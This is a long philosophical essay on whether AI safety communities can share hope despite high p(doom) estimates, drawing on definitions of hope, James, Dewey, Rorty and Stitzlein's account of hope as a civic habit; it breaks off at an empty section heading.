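# Collective hope in AI safety communities

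## Hope, probability and the communities that work on AI safety

Collective hope is hope that people hold as members of a group, acting together for an end they all endorse. Most philosophical writing on hope is about one person's state of mind toward one outcome they wish for. But political movements and congregations also seem to hope as groups, and fields of research may too. The people trying to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence are an odd case because they work on a common problem that some of them think they will probably fail to solve.

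### Hope and optimism

Philosophers usually start from a minimal definition, in which a person hopes for an outcome if she wants it and believes it is possible but not certain. J. P. Day's 1969 version requires only that she think the outcome has some degree of probability, "however small". R. S. Downie's 1963 version was slightly stricter, requiring the outcome to be physically possible and not just free of contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) gives both versions and the consequence most relevant here, that hope requires no minimum probability.

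The belief half of the definition excludes outcomes a person thinks are impossible or certain. Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, gives the example of a chat with Socrates, which a person can wish for but cannot hope for. Someone who is certain the sun will rise tomorrow does not hope for it either.

Optimism is the belief that a good outcome is likely, and a person can hope without it. The philosopher Adrienne Martin imagines a trial of an experimental cancer drug in which the chance of a cure is below 1 percent. A patient who accepts that figure cannot be optimistic about being cured, but she can still hope for it. People conflate the two attitudes in everyday speech, as do some critics of hope in politics, who mistake it for naivety. Blöser, Huber and Moellendorf (2020) reply in *Hope in political philosophy* that if people can hope for very unlikely things, hope is compatible with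 pessimism.

Most philosophers now think the two-part definition leaves something out. Ariel Meirav argued this in 2009 using two prisoners from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. On Meirav's reading, Andy and Red want to escape equally badly and think it equally unlikely. Andy hopes to escape, but Red despairs of it and thinks that hoping in their situation would threaten his sanity. By the two-part definition, both men hope. But Meirav argues that to despair of something is to be without hope of it, so the definition must be missing whatever separates Red from Andy.

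According to Milona and Stockdale (2025), in *Despair*, despair involves a feeling that there is no point in aiming for what one wants. This feeling is different from a low estimate of the odds. An author who despairs of publishing a book may see no reason to keep writing toward publication, even though she still believes that a publisher might take it. Milona and Stockdale also argue that hope and despair over the same thing can sometimes coexist. If they are right, one of Meirav's premises is false, but the two prisoners in his example still differ in some way that neither the strength of their desire nor their estimate of the odds explains.

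Martin's drug trial example makes a related point, though neither patient in it despairs. Alan and Bess want a cure equally and accept the same odds. Alan says he hopes for one, but he enrolled mainly to help future patients and seldom cites his hope to explain what he does. Bess says the bare possibility of a cure keeps her going. Both hope in the minimal sense, but hope plainly has a greater influence on Bess's life.

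To close the gap, Meirav adds that the hoper sees the outside forces on which the outcome depends as being on their side. Jack Kwong adds that the hoper sees a way to the outcome as a genuine possibility, and Milona and Stockdale add that the hoper experiences reasons to promote it. Martin and Philip Pettit look to how the hoper plans and acts. For Martin, the hoper treats the odds as good enough to justify planning and fantasizing. For Pettit, the hoper acts as if the outcome had a good chance, which he calls substantial hope.

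None of these proposals is generally accepted. The minimal definition is still useful as a baseline, because nearly all of the proposals build on it.

### Credence and p(doom)

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). People who worry about AI often quote their p(doom), which is their credence that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

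Estimates of the probability of "doom" look more exact than they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can include extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of any of them. No such event has ever happened, so the probability can't be estimated from past cases. Some people also estimate the risk within a set period, such as the next ten years, while others set no time limit. Two researchers may therefore disagree about the risk even if they both say 20 percent, or agree even if their figures differ.

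*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several public estimates of the chance of AI doom. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In August 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, gave 10 to 20 percent and said in the same interview that such numbers are gut feelings.

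A person's p(doom), even if it is a gut feeling, implies a credence of 1 − p(doom) that the world avoids doom. Minimal hope requires wanting that outcome and having a credence in it strictly between 0 and 1, so it is compatible with any p(doom) except 0 or 100 percent. Optimism, if it means thinking the good outcome more likely than not, requires a p(doom) below 50 percent. Someone with a p(doom) of 90 percent is therefore not an optimist but can still have minimal hope. Even Yampolskiy's figure leaves a one in ten thousand chance of avoiding doom, which is enough for minimal hope in a person who wants that outcome.

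Some philosophers, including Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale, hold that a hope is rational only if its object reaches a certain degree of probability, so she may not be reasonable to hope at such odds. The example of Andy and Red is also a reason not to read too much into anyone's estimate. Two people can share a p(doom) of 80 percent while one keeps working and the other sees no point in it.

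### Who works on AI safety

Much of the work concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good for people. These goals can conflict, since a system might do exactly what its owner intends and harm everybody else. Two researchers who both say they work on alignment can therefore have rather different aims.

AI safety communities are the overlapping groups of people who try to prevent catastrophe from AI. Some work on safety teams at the companies that build the most powerful systems. Independent researchers, often at non-profits, and academics study the same systems from outside. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one of the larger technical specialties, and also counts 49 non-technical organisations. Non-technical work includes policy, where people study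 and propose rules for AI. Campaigners try to persuade the public and politicians, and some want a pause in the development of more powerful systems. The communities also include the funders who pay for much of this work.

Members of AI safety communities share, at a minimum, a belief that the danger from AI is serious. AI researchers in general take it less seriously. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most recruited through a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their exact average means little, but the gap is wide.

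People in AI safety who agree about the danger can still choose different courses of action. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, but stayed in his job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

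Coxon's stated reasons for leaving don't support a comparison to Andy and Red that casts the man who stays as hopeful and the man who goes as despairing. He said the safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, not that it was fake, and he objected to private companies making a decision of this kind alone. Someone could leave for those reasons and still have plenty of hope that governments or the public will step in.

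People in AI safety disagree about more than where to work. *Big Picture AI Safety* draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and its main finding was that the field is more divided than an outsider might infer. Asked what mistakes the movement had made, some interviewees named its support for the leading AI companies, which they thought had contributed to a race, and others named the call for a pause. The interviews show that some members see strategies favoured by others as mistakes, but 17 hand-picked people can't show how common either view is. The sample also included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential organisation in the field that several interviewees criticised.

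People who share a goal often disagree about strategy. Field's survey asked a question closer to the goal, which was when humanity should build artificial general intelligence. He defined this as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The possible answers ranged from never to as fast as possible. The safety researchers he surveyed mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", though he found little consensus within or between the professional groups. People who answer "soon" and "not soon" may want the same future on different schedules, while someone who answers "never" wants a different future.

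### Three claims that do not seem to fit

Put together, these facts make a puzzle. Each of the following claims is plausible taken singly:

1. AI safety communities pursue a shared project, and the project needs hope.
2. A shared hope needs members who hope for the same thing.
3. The members disagree about the odds and about the aim, and some of them expect catastrophe.

Anyone who accepts all three claims must apparently conclude that the project lacks something it needs. This conclusion also assumes that the hope must be shared. If it were enough for each member to hope privately for whatever she wants, the disagreements would do much less damage.

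Disagreement about the odds is the milder of the two problems, at least for minimal hope. A researcher whose p(doom) is 10 percent and a colleague whose p(doom) is 90 percent can both hope that humanity survives. Their disagreement matters only if the project needs the kind of hope that keeps Bess going. Disagreement about the aim is a problem even for minimal hope, because every hope is for something. One member may hope that nobody ever builds a superintelligence while another hopes that somebody builds a safe one, and they cannot both get what they want.

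Members of AI safety communities might share a hope if its aim is described more broadly. Blöser and her co-authors point out, using climate change as an example, that much depends on how people specify what they hope for: that humanity will manage the problem, that warming will stay under 1.5 degrees, or that their own actions will help. Similarly, every member of an AI safety community can hope that AI does not end in catastrophe. But so can nearly everybody else, including people who have never thought about it, so we learn little from that hope about what unites this group in particular.

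Whether the project needs hope is partly a factual question about whether shared hope keeps people acting together, and whether fear or duty might work as well. Climate activists disagree about this. Blöser and colleagues note that Greta Thunberg and Extinction Rebellion regard hope as bad for motivation, while defenders of hope say that it sustains action when the ultimate goal is uncertain. The answer also depends on the kind of hope. The American pragmatists William James, John Dewey and Richard Rorty described a hope that calls for effort without guaranteeing success, and later writers on education have treated hope as a habit that citizens can learn together. Hope of this kind might be able to sustain a project with poor odds.

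Whether a shared hope must have a single object depends on what makes a hope collective, and on whether people can share one while they disagree about what success would be. The political theorist Michael Lamb thinks democratic hopes should stay open-ended, with the community deciding their content through deliberation. Blöser and her co-authors leave open whether a hope reduced to faith in a process can still inspire anyone, and they ask what happens to such a hope in a society too divided to agree even on its institutions.

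A resignation, a few quoted numbers and some interviews are enough to raise the puzzle of this disagreement, but measuring it would take better evidence of what members of these communities believe and how they talk about hope. If many of them do expect to fail, a harder question is whether the community as a whole can go on hoping for something that many of its members do not think will happen.

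## Hope without guarantees: James, Dewey and Rorty

Pragmatism is an American school of philosophy that judges an idea by the difference it makes in practice. William James, one of its founders, ended his 1907 book on the subject with a lecture called *Pragmatism and Religion*. He asked his audience to imagine that the world's creator had consulted them before making it. This world would turn out well only if every agent in it did its "level best", and the creator could not promise that they would. Anyone who found this too dangerous could decline and never exist. James has the creator ask them, "Will you trust yourself and trust the other agents enough to face the risk?"

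William James thought most people would agree to join a world that could be saved only if each agent did its best, because that world is so much like the one they already live in. John Dewey and Richard Rorty later took the same attitude out of religion and into democratic politics, where the other agents are fellow citizens.

### James's offer

James described three attitudes to what he called the salvation of the world, and let his listeners interpret "salvation" as they liked. A pessimist thinks it impossible, and an optimist thinks it inevitable. A meliorist thinks it possible, and more probable as more of the conditions for it are met. James's optimist and pessimist are both certain of the outcome, which is a much stronger view than thinking it likely, so a researcher with a p(doom) of 90 percent is not a pessimist in his sense.

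The meliorist's sense of "possible" requires more than the minimal definition of hope does. James's example is a chicken, which is possible in the bare sense if nothing prevents there being one. A concretely possible chicken also requires an actual egg, and a sitting hen or an incubator makes it more likely still. By the same reasoning, to call the world's salvation possible is to say that some of what it requires already exists. A person can have minimal hope for something she has no idea how to bring about, but a meliorist has to be able to identify some condition for it that is already met.

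James thought that people's ideals are live possibilities partly because there are people willing to work for them. For an ideal to be realized, circumstances must also offer an opportunity, and someone must act on it. The probability of success therefore depends partly on what the hoper and others decide, so she can't determine it just by observing the world before she decides what to do.

The hard part of accepting the offer is trusting the other agents. Taken literally, the creator's condition means that a single shirker would spoil the world. Suppose there were 20 agents, each with an independent 95 percent chance of doing their best. The chance that all of them did so would be about 36 percent. With 100 agents, it would be below 1 percent. Elsewhere in the lecture, James described a less demanding case, a world that grows piecemeal, in which each act saves only the part it covers. In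 that world, one person's failure does damage but doesn't undo what others have achieved.

Trust can also make success more likely. In *The Will to Believe*, an 1896 lecture, James described a few bandits robbing a train full of passengers who are individually brave enough to resist. The bandits can count on one another, whereas each passenger fears that nobody will back him up. If the passengers trusted each other to rise together, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. Believing that others will resist helps to make it true, but the belief doesn't help a passenger who resists when the others are too afraid to join him. James didn't explain how a passenger could tell beforehand whether they would.

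Accepting the offer also means being willing to lose. James said he was willing for there to be "real losses and real losers", and he accepted that he might be one of the losers. He did not think every loss would turn out to serve some higher purpose. He quoted an old Greek epigram in which a drowned sailor urges others to set sail, because many ships came through the storm that sank his.

James had less to say to people who turn the offer down. He blamed their refusal on exhaustion or "morbid minds", and dismissed Hindus and Buddhists as afraid of life, which is a caricature of both traditions. Someone might refuse for a better reason, such as having found the other agents unreliable. Refusal in James's story also means never existing, whereas a person who declines to join a political movement or a field of research can do something else. The thought experiment makes a good case that people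 can reasonably join a risky project without a guarantee, but it doesn't help them decide how bad the odds can get before they should stay out.

### Dewey and the upkeep of democracy

Dewey applied meliorism to particular problems. In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), he defined it as the belief that people can improve present conditions, however good or bad those are, and he expected anyone who held it to study the obstacles to improvement. He wrote that meliorism arouses "a reasonable hopefulness" (quoted in Koopman, *Pragmatism as a Philosophy of Hope*, 2006). He objected to optimism because it comes easily to comfortable people and blinds them to other people's suffering.

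In Koopman's account, meliorism combines two beliefs. Pluralism is the belief that the world is unsettled and things could always be different, and humanism is the belief that human effort often decides how they turn out. Either belief can be false in a particular case. For example, people in the path of a hurricane can be meliorists about their flood defences but not about the hurricane's course.

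Gall (2022), in *Dewey and Rorty Sending Pragmatist Hopes in New Directions*, describes both philosophers as accepting that the world will always contain tragedy and still finding hope in new directions. Neither hoped for a final state in which everything is right. Sanders notes in *Rortyian Hope* that Dewey thought it hopeless even to want an end to conflict. Dewey cared instead about the conditions under which people have their conflicts.

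Dewey called the best of those conditions democracy, by which he meant more than a system of government. In *Creative Democracy*, an address he wrote for his eightieth birthday in 1939, he complained that Americans had behaved as if their democracy were a machine that would keep itself running. He thought the institutions would last only as long as citizens had democratic habits, such as talking through disagreements and treating opponents as people they might learn from, and people lose these habits if they don't use them.

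Dewey gave a reason for preferring democracy, though he did not offer it as a proof. In a passage that Sanders quotes, he argued that consultation and persuasion give more people a better quality of experience than other arrangements do, and added that he could see no other way to justify the preference. Experience could in principle count against this reason. Democratic practice also supplies some of what James's offer lacked, since people who deliberate and work together find out which of their fellow agents do their part. Dewey was vaguer about how to get citizens to take part. Stitzlein (2009) reports in *Reviving Social Hope and Pragmatism in Troubled Times* that critics have faulted him for this. Stitzlein's later work treats hope as a habit that citizens can learn.

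### Why Rorty put hope in place of knowledge

Richard Rorty (1931–2007) became known for attacking the idea that knowledge is a mirror of nature. He argued that people can justify their beliefs to one another but can't step outside all human descriptions to compare a belief with the world as it is in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001) explains that he thought the same about political values. In his view, no argument for liberal democracy will persuade a committed enemy of it unless the argument already assumes liberal values, so democrats should stop waiting for one that doesn't.

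Rorty recommended social hope, a community's hope for a better common future, held without philosophical proof that this future will come. He wrote that to replace knowledge with hope is to stop worrying about whether one's beliefs are well grounded and start worrying about whether one has been "imaginative enough to think up ..." to them.

To Rorty's critics this sounded like mere wishing. A hostile review in the Mises Review asks why anyone should expect his democratic socialism to improve on present conditions, given socialism's record. The question is fair, but Rorty's argument against foundations doesn't stop him from answering it. Experience is direct evidence about whether a particular policy will produce equality, which is a separate question from whether equality is worth wanting. Rorty accepted this, and the same review quotes him conceding that people had tried Marx's main constructive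 proposal, the abolition of private property, and that it "did not work".

Sanders has a better version of the criticism. He thinks a hopeful person can and should have reasons, so long as she treats them as provisional beliefs that support her other beliefs for the time being. Rorty argued against absolute foundations, which are supposed to hold for everyone forever, and then wrote as if he had refuted provisional reasons too. Sanders says Rorty perhaps goes too far, and that seems right. James's egg is the kind of reason a pragmatist can ask for, because it gives a person grounds for hope without proving how things will end.

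### Solidarity and the word "we"

Rorty rejected the widespread assumption that people will make sacrifices for strangers only if they first believe in a common human nature or in universal rights. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989) he wrote that a belief "can still be thought worth dying for" among people who know that nothing deeper than historical accident gave it to them. The philosopher Richard Bernstein, a friendly critic of Rorty for decades, singles out this passage in *Richard Rorty* (Bernstein, 2019).

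Rorty thought people create solidarity, rather than discover it, by coming to see that strangers feel pain and humiliation much as they do. The group they think of as "us" then gets larger. He thought novels and journalism did more for this than philosophy, because they describe the suffering of particular people in detail. But people can also stop caring about strangers. Rorty's example was a famine, in which it might become disloyal to one's family to share food with poor people down the street, though this would normally be the right thing to do. Hope that rests on solidarity may therefore be least secure in emergencies, when a community most needs it.

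Other critics objected to Rorty's use of "we". Christianity Today's *Among the Theologians* recounts an exchange in which a critic named Taylor called Rorty a "cultural imperialist" and advised him to travel east. Kwiek (2003), in *Agents, Spectators, and Social Hope*, is far more sympathetic but finds Rorty's perspective purely American, with little room for loyalty to Europe, say, or to the planet. Stitzlein objects that many Americans feel no joint ownership of their political system and do not feel included when a privileged academic says "our".

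Rorty admitted to being ethnocentric, by which he meant that everyone has to start from the culture that formed them. He also thought that moral progress means widening the "we". The title of his 1998 book comes from the phrase "achieve our country", by the Black novelist James Baldwin. In a book that accuses white America of an unforgivable crime, Baldwin used the phrase for what a "handful" of Black and white people might manage together. *Love Outside the Walls* (2020) argues that a reader who knows this context could not think Rorty was saying that America has all the answers. The context helps against the charge of chauvinism, but it doesn't answer Stitzlein's complaint, because she is asking who gets to say "we" at all. One could ask the same of anyone who claims to speak for humanity about AI.

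### Stories, agents and spectators

Rorty wanted to use stories, rather than a proof that democracy was bound to succeed, to convince people that the goal was worth pursuing and that they could reach it. In *Achieving Our Country* he wrote that anyone who hopes to persuade a nation to exert itself has to remind it of what it can be proud of as well as what it should be ashamed of. He thought the purpose of such stories was to forge a moral identity, not to be accurate. A citizen who sees herself as a successor to union organisers and civil rights marchers has some idea of what to do next, and she knows that people like her have won before.

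ZNetwork's *Society's Pliers* objects that nearly all activists try to establish what happened, whether or not it suits their hopes. This is a good objection to Rorty's remarks about accuracy, because a story about past victories encourages people only while they believe the victories took place. But Rorty was right that somebody has to choose which episodes a country should try to live up to, since the facts don't settle that.

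The book's main contrast, which Rorty drew from Dewey, is between agents and spectators. Spectators explain what is wrong with the system, often with great sophistication, while agents look for something to do about it. Rorty compared Baldwin, his example of an agent, with Elijah Muhammad, the leader of the Nation of Islam. Both men knew what white Americans had done to Black Americans, but Muhammad taught that white people would never change, while Baldwin refused to give up on the country. The comparison is less clear-cut than Meirav's example of two prisoners who agree about their chances of escape, because Baldwin and Muhammad also disagreed about the chances of change.

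Most of the spectators Rorty had in mind were professors. U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2016) quotes his description of "a spectatorial, disgusted, mocking Left" that preferred knowledge to hope. He thought better of the reformers who used elections and legislation between 1900 and 1964 to protect the weak from the strong.

An agent in Rorty's sense doesn't have to expect to win. When an interviewer asked him in 2003 about America's future, he called himself "very pessimistic indeed". Bernstein quotes him saying elsewhere that it would still be better to get people to follow "an improbable scenario" than to give up. This is close to Pettit's substantial hope, though Rorty was willing to tell his audience that the scenario was improbable and ask them to work for it anyway.

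In a 2009 review, Eldridge calls Rorty a "continuous foil" in Judith Green's *Pragmatism and Social Hope* (2008). Green's main objection is that Rorty's hope is not grounded enough in participation. Stitzlein reports her argument that Rorty offered one man's vision, whereas a Deweyan vision draws on history and many people's experience, and its holders expect to correct it. Green thinks hope grows when citizens take an active part in democracy, and she looks for examples in urban planning, environmental groups and peace protests.

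Green is mostly right about this. Rorty knew that participation mattered, and his history of the American left gives full credit to the people at the bottom who "took the risks, suffered the beatings". But he treated their hope as something that storytellers could supply, and said little about how taking part might produce it. Green's other charges are weaker. She accuses him of wanting to gloss over past wrongs, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about what a country should be ashamed of. He feared that people who dwelt only on shame would never act, so he and Green differ mainly over how much attention past wrongs should get. Her claim that hope depends on feeling safe would mean that nobody could accept James's offer, since he warns explicitly that the world is not safe.

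Bernstein's more practical complaint is that Rorty told the left to return to piecemeal reform but said only in very general terms which reforms he favoured and how to build the alliances to pass them. This is a serious gap by Rorty's own standards. First Things' *Utopian Passions* quotes him as saying that giving up the search for foundations is socially useful only when it comes with "fairly concrete prophecies" of a utopian future.

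### Failed prophecies

Concrete prophecies tend to be wrong. Rorty's 1998 essay *Failed Prophecies, Glorious Hopes* discusses two examples, the New Testament and the *Communist Manifesto*. Both texts confidently predict where history is going. Rorty wrote that their predictions have so far been ludicrous flops, and that sincere people have enslaved, tortured and starved millions while reciting one text or the other. He still recommended both as inspirational reading.

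Rorty had already compared the two faiths in *Trotsky and the Wild Orchids* (1992), where he recalled that as a boy in a left-wing family he had felt about Stalin's betrayal of the Russian Revolution the way pious Lutheran children once felt about the Catholic betrayal of Christ.

Rorty's argument depends on separating prediction from hope, which these texts conflate. The predictions were backed by a claim to superior knowledge. The hope, he thought, was the same in both cases. *Failed Prophecies, Glorious Hopes* (2013), a blog post about the essay, quotes him describing it as the hope that "some day we shall be willing and able" to treat everyone's needs with the respect we give to the needs of those we love. Events that show a prediction was false don't in the same way show that the hope was a bad one, since a person can hope for universal care without claiming to know that it is coming.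 So Rorty advised readers to "skip lightly past the predictions, and concentrate on the expressions of hope".

This is a sound way to judge the worth of an aim but a poor way to judge a plan. If communists predicted that abolishing private property would end exploitation, and it didn't, the failure is evidence about the method, and anyone who still wants to end exploitation needs to study that failure closely. Hope also depends partly on prediction, because even minimal hope requires thinking the outcome possible, and enough failures of the right kind could persuade a reasonable person that it is not.

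The distinction is useful to any community that makes forecasts. Suppose a safety researcher predicts that a dangerous AI system will exist by a certain year, and the year passes without one. Her reasons for wanting to prevent a catastrophe are as good as before, though her colleagues should put less weight on the next date she predicts.

Rorty's hope also lacks the certainty that the prophets could offer. Someone who is sure that history is on her side can endure a great deal, but almost any sacrifice along the way may also look acceptable to her. A person who hopes without claiming to know the outcome has less comfort and less excuse for such sacrifices.

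### A recovery from the Dark Years

Rorty wrote one hopeful story of his own, in which disaster comes before a better society. *Fraternity Reigns* (1996), a newspaper essay later reprinted as *Looking Backwards from the Year 2096*, is written as an entry in a reference book published at the end of the twenty-first century. The entry describes how inequality and cheap automatic weapons led to an uprising in American cities in 2014. The economy collapsed, and the military ran the country for thirty years. In 2044 a coalition of trade unions and churches, the Democratic Vistas Party, overthrew the dictatorship. By the time the entry is written, Americans talk about fraternity where they used to talk about rights, and find it hard to believe that the law once let a chief executive earn 20 times as much as the lowest-paid worker.

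The America of 2096 has recovered, but it is isolationist and unambitious, and it lags behind Europe, which already had a welfare state and avoided the worst. Its citizens know how easily they lost their democracy and live with "a sense of fragility". According to the entry, they needed decades of horror to learn lessons that now seem obvious.

Rorty did not believe any of this would happen. In an interview the next year he called it "just an optimistic scenario" and said that, for all he knew, the fascists would win this time. The uprising he imagined for 2014 did not happen, so readers can now treat the essay's failed prophecies as he treated those of Marx.

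Even without its predictions, the essay has some value as an expression of hope. Rorty asks readers to see the inequality around them as people who find it abominable would. He also shows that some of the conditions for recovery already existed in 1996, as James thought a real possibility requires: union locals whose members called each other brother and sister, churches with a tradition of preaching against greed, and the novels of John Steinbeck. The essay's weak point is that Rorty spends only a clause on how unions and churches brought down a military dictatorship, the step readers would most want explained. He had written in 1989 that liberals could no longer tell themselves a story about how to get from the present to a future of freedom and peace, and the essay doesn't really supply one.

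### When nobody is left to learn

Rorty's Americans can learn from their Dark Years because some of them survive. The drowned sailor in James's epigram can recommend going to sea because other ships survived the gale. Dewey's reformers try something, see what goes wrong and try again. If an AI catastrophe killed everybody, nobody would be left to learn from it or try again. A permanent dictatorship would leave survivors, but they could not use what they had learned.

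Rorty read George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a warning that the same developments that had made equality technically possible "might make endless slavery possible". He saw no answer to O'Brien, the novel's torturer, and considered him simply dangerous and possible. He also thought that upbringing shapes people completely, so they have no incorruptible core that would eventually make them rise up against a tyranny. So he can't have based his hope on the belief that people recover from every disaster.

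Willingness to act without a guarantee still makes sense in this case. The world in James's offer might fail, and James thought it reasonable to join anyway. But the method of trial and error is no longer reliable, because it depends on people living through their errors. Suppose every attempt at something new carries a 1 percent chance of ending everything. The chance of surviving 100 attempts is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so a community would probably destroy itself even if it learned all it could from each success.

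James's more forgiving world, where each act saves its own part, doesn't help here either, because extinction would wipe out every part at once. His strict condition is closer to the fear that one reckless developer could undo everyone else's care. Trusting every other agent would then be rash. But people can change the arrangement, for instance with rules and inspections that make the outcome depend on the good behaviour of fewer agents.

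Pragmatists can also try to learn before a disaster happens. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey described deliberation as a rehearsal in imagination, which lets people foresee a disaster without having to live through it. Engineers who make a system fail in a laboratory do something similar, as do regulators who study small accidents. How much this helps depends on whether small failures resemble large ones. If more capable AI systems fail in new ways, lessons from weaker ones may not carry over.

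Learning of this kind requires knowledge of how machines behave, which held little interest for Rorty. Gaskill, in *Rorty against Rorty*, argues that Rorty separated nature from culture too sharply, and that this keeps his work from applying directly to climate change. The same limitation applies to AI, because stories and persuasion might get a company to slow down or a government to pay for research, but they can't make an unsafe system safe. Dewey is the better guide to that part of the problem because he emphasized inquiry.

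James's offer also differs from the situation with AI in that James imagined the creator asking each person whether they would take the risk. In *Pragmatism and Religion* he praised the person who is willing to pay "with his own person" for the ideals he pursues. A developer who goes ahead while believing that there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is risking other people's lives along with her own, and nobody has asked them James's question. James's meliorist could share Jacob Coxon's objection to private companies making such a decision alone, because she can be willing to risk her own life and still think that other people should have a say about theirs.

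## Hope as a habit that citizens learn together

Dewey thought democracy would last only as long as citizens had democratic habits, but he was vague about how they would acquire them. Sarah Stitzlein, a philosopher of education at the University of Cincinnati, takes up that problem in *Learning How to Hope* (2019). She argues that hope is a set of habits that schools and civic groups can teach.

Stitzlein gives her own behaviour as an example of hope without the habit. On the day before Barack Obama's inauguration in January 2009, she was in the snow in New Hampshire, doing public service and carrying a sign that said "Believe". She recalls in an interview with Young (2020), *Can Teaching ‘Hope’ Revive Democracy?*, that within a few months she was back on her couch, expecting politics to get better and doing nothing about it. In an essay for the education magazine Kappan, she writes that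 about 8 million people answered Obama's call to take part, but only about 5 percent of them were still active two years later. The rest may have still wanted the same changes and thought them possible. That would be enough for minimal hope, but Stitzlein wants more from citizens.

### How the habit works

Dewey used the word "habit" for any learned readiness to act in a certain way, including one that a person can examine and change, and not just for routines like brushing one's teeth. Someone with a habit of curiosity, for example, will ask questions in a place she has never been. For Stitzlein, hope is a readiness to look for ways to improve a situation and try them, for one's own sake and often for other people's. She prefers the verb "hoping" because she thinks of hope as an activity.

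The activity starts when people are unsure how to go on, which Dewey called an indeterminate situation. They inquire into what is causing the trouble, then imagine possible remedies and what each would lead to. They settle on a goal close enough to attempt now, which Dewey called an end-in-view, and act on it. If the attempt fails, or the goal turns out to be the wrong one, they change or drop the goal and try again.

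A Templeton Ideas (2021) piece on Stitzlein's work gives the example of a teacher whose pupils fall behind on online homework because they have no internet at home. An optimist would wait for the situation to improve, and a believer in perseverance would expect the pupils to find a way round it. A teacher with the habit of hope changes the format of the homework and checks whether more of it is handed in. Unlike someone with only minimal hope for her pupils, she learns something about what helps each time.

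Imagination also has a political use, because people who want others to join them need to describe what they hope for. Stitzlein uses the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's term "hope narrative" for a story that sets out a group's aims and helps hold the group together. Rorty also wanted hopeful stories, but he mostly left them to writers. Stitzlein has pupils tell their own stories and then ask how feasible each imagined future is and what resources it would take.

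### Hope and grit

Stitzlein developed her account partly as an alternative to grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth defines as passion and perseverance toward a single goal. Duckworth's 2016 book on grit was a bestseller, and some American schools, including the KIPP charter network, taught it.

In the Kappan essay, Stitzlein complains that pupils taught grit learn to keep pursuing their goals but not how to find out whether those goals are worthwhile or how the pursuit affects other people. She also says that a focus on grit encourages schools to celebrate children who succeed despite poverty or racism, when the schools could be addressing those problems. Psychologists measure grit in a way that fits her complaint that it is individualistic. Rioux (2021), who examines how grit and hopefulness are related, notes that they treat grit as a trait of the individual, whereas they define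 resilience as a process of adapting well to an actual threat.

Hope and perseverance are less opposed than they seem, however. Patrick Shade's dissertation *Habits of Hope*, an earlier pragmatist theory, lists persistence among the main habits of hope, along with resourcefulness and courage. Templeton Ideas also presents hope and perseverance as partners, with hope as the map that shows when perseverance makes sense. Stitzlein seems to object specifically to perseverance without inquiry. Suppose a safety researcher has spent five years on a method for controlling AI systems, and the results are getting worse. Grit alone would keep her working on it, but hope in Stitzlein's sense could lead her to abandon the method while still pursuing its aim.

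### Trust and agency

Stitzlein told Young about Save Our Schools, a university course she taught for several years. Her students, who included engineers and biologists as well as future teachers, asked "What should we do?" throughout the course. They began by listening to people in local schools and non-profits. They studied how the schools' problems had arisen, volunteered, and wrote letters to newspapers arguing for changes. At the end they presented their proposals to a panel of state legislators, who advised them on how to turn the ideas into policy.

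The course was meant to build political agency, the ability to take part in public decisions and affect them. Students discover that they have this ability by using it. Stitzlein says the course influenced policy and practice in Ohio's schools. That is encouraging, but it is her own account and leaves open whether the students kept up the habit after they graduated.

Trust is a harder problem, because Stitzlein names mistrust as one of the two main obstacles to teaching hope but also expects hoping together to build trust. This looks circular. The passengers in James's train robbery face the same problem, since each would resist if he could count on the others. The course suggests a way out by starting with tasks where misplaced trust does little harm. A student whose classmates turned up for their interviews has some reason to rely on them in front of the legislators. Similarly, the train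 passengers would have been better able to resist if they had done even a little together before the bandits arrived.

### What the pandemic changed

Schools closed within a couple of months of the book's publication. *Teaching, Enacting, and Sustaining Hope in the Shadow of COVID-19* (Stitzlein, 2022) kept the claim that hope is something people do, often together, but revised much of the surrounding argument.

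She had written the book about political despair and set aside addiction and suicide as more personal matters, but the pandemic persuaded her that she couldn't separate the personal from the political. She notes in her article that 175,000 American children had lost a parent or main carer to COVID-19, and such a loss very likely affects people's political hopes. The pandemic also closed the schools, parks and civic halls where people hope together. Americans might have worked out a common aim there, but they could not agree whether to hope for the end of the virus or for less suffering from it. Many pinned their hopes on Donald Trump or on Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, and waited for him to solve the problem.

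Stitzlein also conceded that hoping takes time and energy, which some people have less of than others, and that urging someone to hope can be unfair or even harmful. She now wants teachers to encourage "bifocal" vision, which moves between present injustice and a better future. Her example is Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, which also insisted on the "fierce urgency of now".

### A discouraged profession

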